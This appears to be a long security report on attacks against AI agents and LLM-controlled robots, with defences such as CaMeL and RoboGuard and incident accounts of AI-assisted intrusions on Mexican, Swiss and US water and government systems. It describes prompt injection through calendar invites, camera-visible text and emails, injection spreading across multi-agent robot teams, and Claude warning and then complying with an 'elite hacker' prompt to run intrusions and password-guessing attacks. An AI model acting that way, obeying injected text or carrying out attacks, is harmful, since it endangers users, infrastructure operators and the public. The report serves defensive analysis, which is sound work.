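If ordinary software holds a command until the user approves it, a hijacked model cannot start the boiler by itself. This check would probably have worked in Tel Aviv, because someone who asks about meetings and is then asked to approve starting the boiler has good reason to refuse.

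How well a confirmation screen protects the user depends on what it shows. In Google's own example, the screen lists the calendar events that Gemini is about to delete. Details taken directly from the tool call are harder to falsify than a summary written by the model. Showing the user the source material helps less because, as Chang and colleagues note, the model may receive text that the screen does not display.

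Confirmation is a weaker defence when the hostile action resembles the request. If the occupant asks for a warmer flat and hidden text changes the temperature from 21 to 28 degrees, they may miss the change when they glance at the screen.

Every confirmation request also takes time and attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, though they do not measure how often this happens. Chang and colleagues did not test confirmation as a separate defence, so their figures do not show this either. Nassi and colleagues did not count a countdown with a cancel button towards their lower ratings because it puts the burden on the user, but they inconsistently counted confirmation requests, which do the same.

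### Giving the agent fewer permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The simplest way to apply it here is for the occupant never to connect the boiler to Gemini. No text can then operate the boiler through the assistant, but the occupant can't use Gemini to control the boiler either. Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off agents they do not need. They do not want manufacturers to rely on users to do this, because most users are not security experts.

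A version with fewer drawbacks grants permissions for one request at a time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a system in which the model selects the tools it needs before it reads any outside material, and a controller disables the rest. A question about meetings requires only the calendar, so the model could not have switched on the boiler.

This protects only the tools the task does not need. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, where an injected instruction could still cause the agent to send out confidential data in a plausible message. Similarly, if the occupant asks Gemini to heat the flat before the first meeting of the day, the boiler tool has to be available while Gemini reads the invitations.

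### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

Another approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive the model, and to design the system so that a deceived model cannot choose an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
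| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the values that go into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about that document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside data and has no tools | Corrupt the data that the planner passes along unread |
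| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it, in case the request itself contains hostile text | Influence the steps before the deletion |

These designs all give up some flexibility. An action selector can take only the actions on its list, and an agent with a fixed plan cannot change it when it reads something unexpected.

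#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and program-writing designs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from outside text. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against security rules.

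If Gemini had worked this way, the request about upcoming events would have produced a program that read the calendar and displayed the answer. Only the model without tools would have seen the invitation. Even if the invitation had completely deceived that model, the program would have contained no call to the boiler. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that this design guarantees that an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

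A wrong answer can still matter when the program uses it. If the occupant asks for heating two hours before the first meeting, a false meeting time will start the boiler at the wrong hour. A security rule could keep values in strangers' invitations from reaching the boiler, but then the occupant's legitimate request would fail too.

In Chang and colleagues' test, one of the 40 new attacks succeeded against CaMeL, the best result of any defence they tried. The attacks were designed to change the content of an action rather than add another one, which a fixed plan does not prevent. But with CaMeL, the agent completed only 27.5% of its users' tasks.

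*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a more favourable assessment, describing CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Part of the difference may come from Chang and colleagues' choice of an inexpensive model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found that the performance penalty of their own extended version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable.

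Wang and colleagues argue that most test sets favour isolation, because the user's request already contains everything the agent needs to plan. Real users often want an agent to read something and then decide what to do. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such tasks, none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some used up to three times as much computation as an undefended agent.

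#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but Gemini consists of several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and attacked it through text in a database. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data, but the second included it in a request to the third. The third treated the whole request as instructions from its user and sent private data to an outsider.

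Giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data fixed this. On a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The database attack shows that CaMeL on each agent does not guarantee safety, despite the low success rate. An assistant that passes requests from a calendar agent to a home agent needs protection across the whole path, as do robots that take orders from language models.

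### Limits in the boiler

Even if every defence in the assistant had failed, a thermostat with a fixed upper limit would have stopped the boiler from heating indefinitely, leaving a warm flat and a higher bill. A separate cut-out, like the office boiler's, would have shut the boiler off if the thermostat had failed too. Both protections work regardless of the text Gemini has processed. The researchers' "moderate" safety rating for the boiler is consistent with such protection.

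The thermostat's temperature limits have to be beyond the assistant's control. If Gemini can raise the setting, so can anyone who hijacks Gemini, up to the maximum fixed by the manufacturer or installer. A fixed minimum is useful too, since an attacker could turn the heating off in freezing weather.

These limits would not have prevented the boiler from starting. Nassi and colleagues note that a user who is away might take hours or days to notice, and a thermostat would let the boiler keep the empty flat warm all that time. A timer that switches the boiler off after an hour or two would reduce the waste.

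The shutters are harder to protect in this way. A boiler becomes dangerous above a certain temperature, but an open shutter is normal in the morning and a risk when the occupant is away or undressed. No simple sensor in the motor can detect the difference, so the protection has to come from a confirmation step, limits on the assistant's permissions, or making a wall switch the only way to open the shutters.

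## Robots that take orders from language models

A robot can move around and carry objects, so it gives an attacker more options than the boiler in Tel Aviv, which could do little except heat water. The chain is also shorter, because the model writes a plan that other software turns almost directly into movement. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers in 2024 made robots behave dangerously using jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. Later work has looked at how such failures pass through a robot's software and what could stop them.

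### From an instruction to a motor

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps a typical design with three parts: a ground robot, a nearby computer called an edge server, and a language model in the cloud. A warehouse worker might type an order such as "Take the boxes to the loading bay".

1. The user interface on the edge server accepts the instruction.
2. A prompt builder combines it with safety rules, notes from earlier steps and a description of the scene, which another program writes from camera images and sensor readings.
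3. The cloud model receives this prompt and returns a plan.
4. An orchestrator matches each step of the plan to one of the robot's skills, such as driving to a point, and sends the commands over a wireless link.
5. The robot's motion controller turns the commands into signals for the motors.

Nagaraja and colleagues identify six crossings where information or movement enters or leaves a protected part of the system. A designer could add a check at each crossing.

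| Crossing | What could go wrong | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Someone submits a harmful instruction or falsifies the robot's status reports | A secure login, and limits on what each operator may request |
| Edge server and cloud model | The model returns an unsafe plan, or an intruder swaps the plan on the way | An encrypted connection, and a test of every plan against safety rules |
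| Outside camera and edge server | An attacker replaces the video or puts misleading text in view | Proof that the video comes from the right camera, and no obedience to text in the scene |
| Outside services | A map or document contains false data or hidden instructions | A short list of approved services, and a record of what they return |
| Edge server and robot | An intruder alters or replays commands, or jams the link | Signed commands, speed limits, and an automatic stop when the link fails |
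| Robot and its surroundings | Deceptive signs or false GPS signals mislead the sensors | Comparison of several sensors, and a physical stop |

They then trace three attack chains through the design. They base these on published attacks and did not try them on a robot.

In one attack chain, the operator enters a harmful instruction. The interface checks the format of the text but cannot recognise its harmful purpose, and no later component independently checks whether the resulting plan is safe. Safety therefore depends on the model's own training. A login reduces the number of people who can try this attack, but it does not stop a malicious employee or someone with a stolen password.

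Another attack begins with text in view of a camera. The scene program includes this text in its description, where the text can act as a prompt injection. The attacker can then change the robot's whole plan, whereas fooling an older robot's camera might make it mistake one object for another. Proving that the video is genuine does not help if the misleading sign is really there. A designer could let the scene program report only objects and positions from a fixed list, which keeps data apart from instructions much as the defences for software assistants do, but the robot could not then read labels.

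The third begins with an outside service that the cloud model consults while planning. This exchange happens on the model provider's computers, so the edge server has no record of it and cannot inspect the service's reply. The robot's owner could turn off the model's access to such services or route the requests through the edge server.

In all three chains, the orchestrator sends the robot an unsafe plan. A check at that point would cover all three, wherever the hostile text came from. It would also help when hostile text saved in the system's memory affects later plans, after the attacker has gone.

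### Several robots, one model

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) measured how far an injected instruction spreads when several robots share a model. They made 252 runs in a simulated kitchen, without safety filters, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The robots had to put three foods or three pieces of tableware in the fridge, or slice four foods. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg, or put a knife in the microwave.

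The researchers inserted the hostile text directly, either with the task or among a robot's observations, as if a camera had read it from a notice. Attacks through a real camera would therefore probably succeed less often.

With one robot on the first food task, the robot carried out harmful actions in 54 of 80 attacked runs. In ten of those 54, it also finished its own job. It resisted the attack and finished the job in only six of the 80. Longer attacks were harder to sustain. When the attacker's text came through the observations, the robot completed on average 63% of the attacker's actions for the two-step goal, but only 15% for the four-step goal.

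For teams, the software normally puts every robot's observations into a single model call, which returns an action for each robot. When the researchers altered only the first robot's observations, the second robot also took harmful actions in all five runs, but altering only the second's observations never affected the first. The researchers attribute this to the order of the prompt, because the model had already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reached the hostile text. In teams of three, an injection aimed at the first robot reached each of the others in 60% of runs, while one aimed at the last robot reached neither.

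The model often gave the harmful work to a robot whose own observations were clean. In 13 of the 30 attacked team runs, the robots completed both their job and the attacker's goal, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack.

The researchers then gave each of two robots its own model call, containing only that robot's observations, and again attacked the first.

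| Result over five runs | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the second robot took harmful actions | 60% | 0% |
| Share of the attacker's actions completed | 90% | 50% |
| Share of food items put away | 80% | 60% |
| Runs in which the whole task was finished | 3 | 2 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate. The same shared-call test produced 100% spread in the earlier round and 60% in this one. Separate calls stopped the spread, but the first robot still followed the text in its own observations. The robots also still shared a memory, and a more elaborate message reached the second robot through it. The second robot took a harmful action in one run of five.

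### An ordinary command in a dangerous room

A filter that receives only the text of an instruction can block an order to hit a cat, but it can't tell whether "close the microwave" is dangerous, because that depends on whether a cat is in the way of the door. It has to treat the instruction the same way in either case, so it will either block a normal chore or let the cat get hurt.

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones in a simulator. They tested twelve AI models that received camera images and controlled a robot arm step by step. When asked directly, ten of the twelve classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. When the same models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. In a scene with a cat, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the danger to the animal when asked. When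 it controlled the arm, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but the arm hit it.

Harm was most common when only the image revealed the hazard. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. The instructions that set up the robot did not mention safety, and the model ran at low reasoning settings, so a more careful set-up might cause less harm.

They also tested models trained to turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. These models almost never declined a task. They caused little harm only because they could rarely do what they were told. Extra training on harmless tasks made them more capable and more harmful. A low rate of harm from a robot that usually fails its tasks is therefore poor evidence that a more capable one will be safe.

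Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested three OpenAI models as coding agents that wrote and ran their own programs to control a robot arm. Across 36 simulated tasks, the agents never refused or asked for confirmation, and between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome. Unsafe outcomes included offensive drawings and altered settings as well as physical hazards. GPT-6 Astra produced more of them at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Sun and Zhang suggest that a more capable agent is more likely to finish a harmful task.

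### Checking the plan before it runs

A guardrail is separate software that inspects what a robot is about to do and can block or change it. Ravichandran and colleagues built one called RoboGuard, which checks whole plans. Its designer writes general rules, such as not harming people. A language model that never receives the user's text applies these rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and produces specific constraints. If a person is standing in region 2, one constraint might be:

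G ¬goto(region 2)

RoboGuard's constraints are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so together they can express the rule that the robot must never drive to region 2. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and", and ordinary software then tests the robot's plan against them step by step. If the plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies them all.

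Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always meets the constraints, whatever an attacker has made the planning model write. The proof does not guarantee that the constraints are right. In some tests, for example, RoboGuard had to work out that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. It also needs an accurate map, because it cannot protect a person the sensors have missed.

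In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the best jailbreak from 92.3% to 2.3%, and on a real wheeled robot it reduced the rate from 100% to zero. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed all its safe tasks.

The results were weaker in an outside comparison. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails in a simulated home with 300 harmful instructions and five kinds of jailbreak. The planner was OpenAI's GPT-4o, another old model. The figures for the two classifiers, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, are for versions that read only the instruction.

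| Guardrail | What it does | Attacks that ended in harm | Running time on safe tasks, relative to no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | 1 |
| AgentSpec | Matches each action against fixed rules | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| RoboGuard | Tests the plan against rules fitted to the surroundings | 23.9% | 2.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Classifies the instruction as safe or unsafe | 20.1% | About 1 |
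| EMBGuard | Classifies the instruction as safe or unsafe | 19.7% | 0.96 |
| MADRA | Has several models debate the instruction | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | Tests each action against rules that a model writes | 5.8% | 4.45 |

RoboGuard's own tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour by a mobile robot, such as blocking an exit. The household instructions covered ten categories of risk, including fire and poisoning. This difference probably explains part of the gap.

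The RoboSafe guardrail let through the least harm. It reviews recent actions and predicts the likely result of the next one, and can then block that action or ask for a new plan (*RoboSafe*, 2025). But it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) recommends reporting safety and useful work separately, so that a system does not look secure merely because it stops the robot.

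Both classifiers performed worse against attacks when they also received the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmless objects filling most of the picture make the warning signs in the text harder to detect. The choice of test may also matter, because the instructions came from SafeAgentBench, and *Refusals That Bend* (2026) points out that its hazards are apparent from the instruction alone. The result therefore does not show that a guardrail can do without a camera when only the image reveals the hazard, such as a cat beside the microwave.

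*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors that run beside the controller. The monitors can block a transfer that would mix incompatible chemicals. Pouring is an ordinary action in a laboratory, and the danger depends on what is already in the container. Another guardrail, AuthGuard-R, checks whether an action is part of the mission that an authorised person approved. A hijacked robot that carries a parcel to the wrong room may break no safety rule, but it would fail this check.

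### Limits on speed, force and place

Guardrails that rely on language models are slow. RoboGuard averaged 7.6 seconds per task and RoboSafe 22.8. Such delays may be acceptable before a trip across a warehouse but are far too long when an arm is about to hit someone. Limits in the motion controller can act much faster because they do not interpret the command. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes simple rules applied just before execution as less general than formal methods, but efficient against immediate hazards such as collisions.

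A speed limit is effective because a moving object's energy is proportional to the square of its speed. Halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy and gives people more time to move away. A force limit stops or reverses a robot arm when it meets too much resistance. Some designs also have a second, simpler controller to fall back on. *GARV* (2026) cites SOTER, a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a safety controller whose behaviour engineers have verified.

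As with the thermostat in Tel Aviv, the agent must not be able to change the robot's limits. In one of Sun and Zhang's tests, a hostile email led the agent to edit the robot's configuration file and cut a joint's permitted rotation from 320 degrees to 40. This made the arm less useful without making it more dangerous, but the same kind of file also sets speed caps and gripper ranges.

A fixed limit must also suit the worst case, so the robot is slow even in an empty room. *CSF* (2026) describes a filter that changes a robot's movements according to who is present. The filter chose the right rule for every unsafe command tested, but the researchers had specified who was in the scene, which a working robot would have to detect for itself.

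A geofence is a rule that keeps a robot inside or outside a marked area. It relies on the robot's estimate of its position, so outdoors, false GPS signals can defeat a geofence but not a locked gate.

An emergency stop lets a person halt the motors whatever the model orders, as long as its circuit does not depend on the same software, but someone has to be close enough to press it in time. Robots also need to stop by themselves when they lose contact. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that without such a fail-safe, a robot might continue its last action indefinitely if an attacker jams its link. Stopping can also do harm, because a drone that cuts its motors falls and an arm that loses power may drop its load.

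A robot can cause harm without moving dangerously. In Chang and colleagues' tests, actions such as putting medicine within a child's reach led to a hazardous result in 61.1% of runs. A robot can put the medicine there slowly and gently, without leaving its permitted area.

### Is the model or the machine at fault?

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures, and the cause affects who should fix them. If the language model is the main problem, its developer can train it to refuse more reliably, and the robot's maker can filter the model's input. The experiments with robot teams support the view that the model is the main problem. The simulated robots carried out almost everything the model attempted, and changing only the model calls changed how far the attack spread.

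Robots without language models also fail when someone deceives their sensors or sends false commands to their motors. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) start from the physical system. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published by the research organisation RAND, they argue that existing good practice for such systems could manage the risks in most settings if people applied it properly. They make an exception for mobile, dexterous robots combined with a future AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, and suggest that governments consider banning some combinations of abilities. They also favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones, because a hijacked floor cleaner can do less damage than a hijacked humanoid.

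Ma and colleagues attribute many failures to a mismatch between the language model and the robot's controller. A plan to grasp a fragile glass quickly can match the user's request and still break the glass, because the language model does not account for friction and force. A controller can also stay within every limit on movement while carrying out an unsafe goal. Safety information gets lost between the layers because the controller receives a path to follow without the reasons behind it.

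GPT-6 Astra's collision with the cat fits this account well. The model recognised the danger and tried to avoid it, so teaching it that cats are fragile would not have been enough. The robot also needed a way to measure the distance to the cat as the door moved and stop in time.

Ma and colleagues go further and call checks made before execution fundamentally insufficient, because the scene can change afterwards. This is a good argument against checking only once. RoboGuard partly addresses the problem by updating its constraints during the task. In one real-world test, its map contained no people at first, so it let the robot explore. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and prevented a collision. This still depends on the robot detecting the person early enough. Ma and colleagues also note that industrial robot standards such as ISO 10218 and ISO 15066 were designed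 mainly for structured work areas, where people's movements are easier to predict than in a home.

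## The Monterrey water utility, January 2026

In January 2026 an intruder used AI models to help break into the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models did much of the technical work for the intruder, whereas the attacks on Gemini and on robots made a model act against its own user. Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the plant's controls and tried to log in to it, but the attempts failed. Investigators found no sign that the intruder reached the controls.

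### The wider campaign and the evidence

The campaign that hit the utility also hit federal and state agencies across Mexico between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* lists 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations among the stolen data. From the utility, according to the security company SOCRadar, the attackers stole about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids, all of it office material.

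Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the campaign and published a first account in February and a technical report in April. Gambit counts nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. Live Science attributes the campaign to a small group, while Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) attributes it to a single operator who was after money. Nobody has publicly named a suspect.

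Gambit asked Dragos, a company that sells security products for industrial plants, to help investigate the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, draws on more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them attack scripts written by AI. These files are better evidence of what the intruder tried than of what happened inside the plant. Dragos therefore says only that it saw no further evidence of a breach of the control systems. The lack of traces should be read with some caution, because the Polish investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack on the smaller heat plant.

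### What each model did

Claude planned the intrusion, wrote and ran the tools, and rewrote them when something failed. The GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in structured Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude wrote entirely from publicly known techniques. A second tool, for controlling compromised computers remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

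Once inside the office network, the intruder told Claude to explore it and gather information. Within hours Claude had found a server that collects data from industrial equipment and lets staff monitor and control it through a web page. Although the intruder had given it no background on industrial systems, Claude identified what the software was for, rated the server as a valuable target and noted that its login page asked for only a single password. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran a large automated guessing attack, which failed.

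Dragos says that Claude identified the target "independently", and in publicity for the full report it stresses what the AI did "without being asked". WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the American water industry's security-sharing body, says however that the AI recommended the password attack and then carried it out, which leaves open whether the intruder approved it in between. Claude did choose the target, but the intruder had asked it to search broadly through a network they had already broken into, and such a search should be expected to find an industrial server.

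### Where the chain stopped

| Link | How far the intruder got |
|---|---|
| Entry | Broke into the office network |
| Takeover | Ran AI-written tools there and copied office records |
| Reach | Got as far as the login page of the server linked to the plant, but not past it |
| Command | No sign of any |
| Physical effect | None reported |

As far as the published evidence shows, one password stopped the intruder at the login page. The password lists used in the attack combined factory defaults with guesses tailored to the utility, so the real password was presumably neither a default nor easy to guess. Network segmentation had already partly failed, because an intruder on an office computer could open the login page.

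A single password is weak protection for a water system. In Ukraine, intruders used stolen passwords to get through the same kind of barrier, and at the smaller Polish heat plant, intruders got in with a factory default. The Monterrey intruder would not have needed to guess if they had found the right password in a stolen file.

Even if the intruder had got past the login, they would still have needed a command that the controllers accepted and enough specialist knowledge of the pumps and valves to choose a harmful one.

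### Guarding the crossing between office and plant

Utilities connect their offices to their plants so that managers can see how much water is flowing and maintenance planners can tell which pumps are wearing out. An intruder going from the office to the plant has to pass through one of these connections, which makes them good control points. Defenders can concentrate on these few connections instead of trying to protect every office computer equally well.

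The strongest measure is a one-way gateway, because an intruder could not send a command through it even with a working password. Engineers could no longer adjust the plant from their desks either, and some utilities with scattered pumping stations and few staff will not accept that.

Where commands have to cross between networks, a second login step keeps an intruder from getting in with only a guessed password. The step has to be in place before an intruder breaks in, because someone already inside can redirect the login codes, as happened at Petro Rabigh.

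Limiting password guesses removes much of the advantage of automation. If a login page accepts five attempts every 15 minutes, an attacker gets 480 attempts a day, whether a person or a model is making them. Locking the account is riskier in a plant, because an attacker could shut out the operators by deliberately entering wrong passwords. A delay is safer, provided operators have another way in from the control room.

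A burst of failed logins should also set off an alarm, since only a few employees need to use such a page. This alarm would go off before anyone has sent a command to a machine.

Dragos mainly recommends that companies monitor activity inside their plant networks to detect intrusions. It accepts that firewalls, segmentation, password changes and security updates remain necessary, but argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve. Dragos sells a platform for such monitoring and advertises it on the page that offers the full report. The months of unnoticed intrusion in Ukraine suggest the advice may still be sound, but Monterrey is poor evidence for it because a preventive measure worked there.

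### What AI added

The clearest gain was speed. Dragos estimates that Claude cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours, and says that mapping a network and finding its industrial part normally takes considerably longer than it did here. These are the judgements of experienced investigators, and nobody ran the same intrusion without AI for comparison.

Claude also helped the intruder recognise industrial systems. A specialist would probably have recognised the server immediately, but this intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it, and might otherwise have overlooked the server while looking for tax records.

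Dragos concludes more broadly that AI can now point criminals who know how to break into office networks towards industrial plants, which far fewer criminals know anything about. That is a good reason to expect more attempts to move from office networks into plant systems, including by people who were looking for something else. It does not follow that more attempts will succeed, or that the intruders will know what to do once inside. Many thieves would also have no motive to stop a pump, though an extortionist might value being able to.

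The models contributed no new attack techniques, and Dragos found no new capability specific to industrial systems. The weaknesses were familiar, such as poor passwords and open network connections between office and plant. Dragos also says that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger. Dragos sells protection against such attacks and has little to gain from playing them down, which makes this part of its assessment more credible. However, the assessment covers attacks only up to the spring of 2026, and at least one of the models in the Mexican campaign, GPT-4.1, was already old by then.

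### What the model providers could see and stop

A company that runs a model on its own computers can try to interrupt an attack by training the model to refuse, monitoring how customers use it, and closing accounts. All three measures were used in the Mexican campaign, but they did not prevent the thefts.

Claude's refusal was the first safeguard to fail. According to a news report quoted by Schneier in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the user asked Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. Claude at first warned about malicious intent, but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

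OpenAI also banned the intruder's accounts. It said that it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply, as reported in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Gambit and Dragos that GPT models processed the stolen data. The models may have refused requests to carry out attacks but accepted requests to sort and summarise records, which look like office work.

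Splitting the work this way makes monitoring harder. Anthropic could see the planning and the tools, while OpenAI could see data arriving for analysis, so neither could see the whole operation. A provider also cannot easily tell an intruder from a security tester the owner has hired, because both make the same requests.

Monitoring has worked better elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that its own monitoring had detected a spying campaign, since disrupted, in which suspected Chinese state hackers had manipulated Claude into attacking some 30 targets. Check Point Research points out that the announcement contained no technical evidence that others could check, and that independent researchers disputed it. In the Mexican campaign, outsiders recovered and examined a record of the attack.

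Timing matters most for a water utility. Claude found the server within hours of getting into the office network, so a provider would have had to notice and act within hours to protect the crossing. Closing accounts in February was too late for that, and it may not have stopped the attackers for long. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, appears to connect the activity in Gambit's report with a group that was still active in June 2026.

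### The Swiss cases, November 2026

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported its first confirmed attacks with AI agents on 24 November 2026. The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* says that the attackers used agents that look for weaknesses, choose tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step by themselves. Security testers use the same software. The agents exploited weaknesses such as default passwords and known flaws in internet-connected systems, and could switch methods when a defence blocked one. The number of such agents available online had almost doubled since October.

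The notice doesn't give the number of cases, but says that every attack the agency knew of had compromised the victim's IT systems. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a slightly different account. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he spoke of five confirmed attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded. There were no major outages.

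The figures kept changing. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) and Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) give later counts.

| Date | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No number given | All |
| 26 November | 5, including 3 on critical infrastructure | 4, including 2 on critical infrastructure |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 |
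| 7 December | 12 | 3, plus a test by paid researchers |

The number of successes fell from four to three while the total doubled, probably because the December counts leave out the small and medium-sized companies that had come forward voluntarily. If so, the number of successful attacks on critical infrastructure rose from two to three, while the number of attempts rose from three to ten. The early impression that AI agents always get in came from a handful of cases, and organisations may be quicker to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt.

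"Critical infrastructure" also covers many kinds of organisation here. The three successful attacks in the December counts hit a cantonal authority, an IT service provider and an educational institution. Six of the attacks targeted cantonal authorities, and both attacks on financial companies failed. None of the successful attacks described by sector involved a power or water company, so these cases show entry and takeover, with no sign that anyone reached a physical machine.

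The University of Lugano says attackers took data on about 8,000 users in mid-November through a flaw in software for creating forms. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, told SRF that the attack appeared automated because the logs showed that the intruder had opened all the files at once. An ordinary script can do that too, so this alone would not prove that an AI agent was responsible. The NCSC shares technical indicators for recognising these agents with infrastructure operators but has not included them in its public notice.

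In the first half of 2026 the agency received 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026), or about eight a week. Twelve reports involving AI agents within a few weeks would be a substantial share of the usual number, although the publicity may have led victims to look for AI where they previously would not have.

Some of these agents can run on models that anyone can download. No provider is then watching the conversation or able to close an account, so the organisations under attack have to protect themselves. The NCSC advises them to put fewer systems on the internet, to require a second login step on those that remain, and to install critical updates for them within 24 hours. A plant that has to test updates and schedule an outage usually cannot meet that deadline, which is a strong reason to keep its equipment off the internet.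 Two weeks before its notice on AI agents, the NCSC had warned that attackers were still getting into vulnerable cooling and refrigeration controls in Switzerland and elsewhere in Europe.

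## Attacks on American water systems and exposed controllers, 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in other states soon reported similar attacks. These attackers got further than the intruder in Monterrey, who never got past a login page. They stopped pumps and lowered water pressure, and a utility in Georgia told its customers to boil their water. Most of the affected utilities kept running because their staff could operate the equipment by hand. No public evidence links AI to the July attacks, but about three weeks later US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts for industrial controllers.

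### Effects at the utilities

The security company Tenable gives the fullest public list of victims in *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026), last updated on 10 August. Michigan state officials quoted in Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) said that all nine systems attacked in the state were operating safely.

| Place | What happened to the equipment | Effect on residents |
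|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Computer controls failed, and the well and treatment plant stopped for about two hours | The city asked about 1,700 people to save water |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Staff disconnected equipment at water towers and sewage pumping stations and worked by hand | None reported |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | The attack affected some automatic controls | None reported |
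| Maple Plain, Minnesota | No details published, but the city declared a local emergency | None reported |
| Clayton County, Georgia | Pressure dropped, and the utility restored service within hours | A boil-water notice covered 300,000 customers |
| Columbus, Georgia | The utility detected an intrusion | Drinking water unaffected |
| Nine systems in Michigan | Activity matched the federal warnings | None reported |

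In Braham, an operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that crews then took the plant offline while they looked for the cause, so part of the interruption may have been a precaution. Meanwhile, the city used water stored in a tank.

The most serious effect yet tied to a named utility was in Clayton County. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, according to a joint notice of 30 July from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CPO Magazine's *CISA* reports that the attacks posed no risk to water safety. That is hard to reconcile with a boil-water notice, although none of these accounts mentions contaminated water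 or illness. The FBI and EPA also list flooding among the effects but do not say where it happened.

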